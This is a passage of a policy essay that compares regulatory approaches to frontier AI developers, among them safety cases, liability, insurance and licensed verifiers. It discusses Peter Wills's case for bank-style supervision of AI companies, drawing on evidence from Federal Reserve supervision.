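On November 18, a panel that included Hadfield recommended making the scheme much stronger. Its main proposals are that the state write baseline standards and that developers be required to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The panel also wants the state to license verifiers and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,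 Anthropic releases*. Assigning them would remove the worst conflict of interest. Writing the standards would take more expertise than California has needed so far, and the legislature has not yet acted on any of the proposals.

### What happens to the model?

The table compares what each rule would do in the example. It assumes that the law makes verification compulsory, as the California panel recommends.

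| Rule | When staff can start using the model | What the regulator still has to know | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | When an official accepts the case | Where such arguments usually fail | She accepts a polished case that she can't judge |
| Rules on risk management | When the company completes its own review | What a good review looks like | The review takes place and misses the danger |
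| Strict liability | Immediately | Nothing beforehand; a court must later trace the harm | Nobody traces the harm, or the company can't pay |
| Compulsory insurance | When an insurer agrees to cover it | How much cover to require | The insurer relies on the developer's answers and ignores losses above its limit |
| Licensed verifier | When the verifier approves it | Which verifiers are competent and honest | The verifier wants the next contract |

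Of these rules, strict liability requires the least expertise from the regulator, but it also lets the model be used soonest and does the least about harm that no company could pay for. I would use it for ordinary accidents where courts can measure the loss, such as an agent damaging another company's systems. A safety case requires the most expertise because an official has to understand the argument, though finding a flaw in an argument usually takes less skill than running the tests. It is also the only one that keeps the model out of use until a public official agrees.

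Combining the rules helps. A state-assigned verifier could examine the safety case, and an insurer could base its price partly on the verifier's findings. But if they all rely on the same test results from the developer, they will all repeat any mistakes in those results. Except for liability, none of these rules affects an internal model that the regulator has never heard of.

### Learning by supervising

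In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that regulators should learn more about companies instead of making do with less information. He defines supervision as broad powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, can read internal documents, question employees at any level, review new products before they go on sale, and require changes.

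For AI, he proposes banning certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports, follow up on whatever worried them, and spread good safety practices among companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Governments could hold off on detailed rules that might soon be out of date while officials gained the expertise to write better ones.

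In the example, a supervisor could read the company's internal review and sit in on the meeting that approved the model. She could ask the staff which tests they had dropped, and delay the model's use until they answered. On the first model she supervised, she might not know whether to believe them. By the fifth, she would know what this company's reviews normally look like and whose worries tend to be justified, which is much of the tacit knowledge that reports leave out.

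That is also the argument for giving each company its own team. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports and met the banks' managers regularly. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) gives an example of what supervisors ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A company can prepare for a standard form much more easily than for questions like that. Continuous contact also helps supervisors keep track of internal models, which can change substantially between scheduled assessments.

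Assigning a team to each frontier developer is expensive, but there are few of them. A team of 20 for each of five companies would require 100 people. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $30 million a year, which is three times the budget of the US testing centre but much less than one leading model costs. Developers could pay through fees, as many banks do.

Evidence from banking suggests that closer supervision can reduce risk. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, and Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared them with similar banks elsewhere that do not. The closely supervised banks made less risky loans and coped better with downturns, yet they were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. If the main danger from AI is a rare catastrophe, though, AI supervisors will have less to learn from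 than bank supervisors, who can at least see loans go bad.

Wills recognises that discretion can produce arbitrary or biased decisions. In American banking, federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. An AI developer could similarly get different answers depending on which supervisor was assigned to it, and confidentiality would make the difference hard for outsiders to see. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts supervision only where no other approach would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion. Requiring supervisors to give written reasons and letting developers appeal would help, though each appeal would take up the time of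 staff who are hard to hire.

The other danger is that officials become too familiar with the companies they supervise, as embedded evaluators can. Wills notes that supervisors are especially likely to become too deferential when the industry pays much more. Bank regulators rotate staff between banks, make them wait before joining a bank they supervised, and examine one issue across several banks at once. Comparing companies seems the most promising for AI, because an official sees different answers without losing what she has learned about one developer. Rotation would soon return officials to companies they had already supervised, because there are only a handful.

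Supervisors can also fail to act on a problem they understand. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

A legislature could reduce this risk by combining supervision with a safety case. Permission to use an internal model might expire after 90 days unless a supervisor renewed it and gave written reasons. An overworked supervisor might renew it without much thought, but the permission would lapse if she did nothing.
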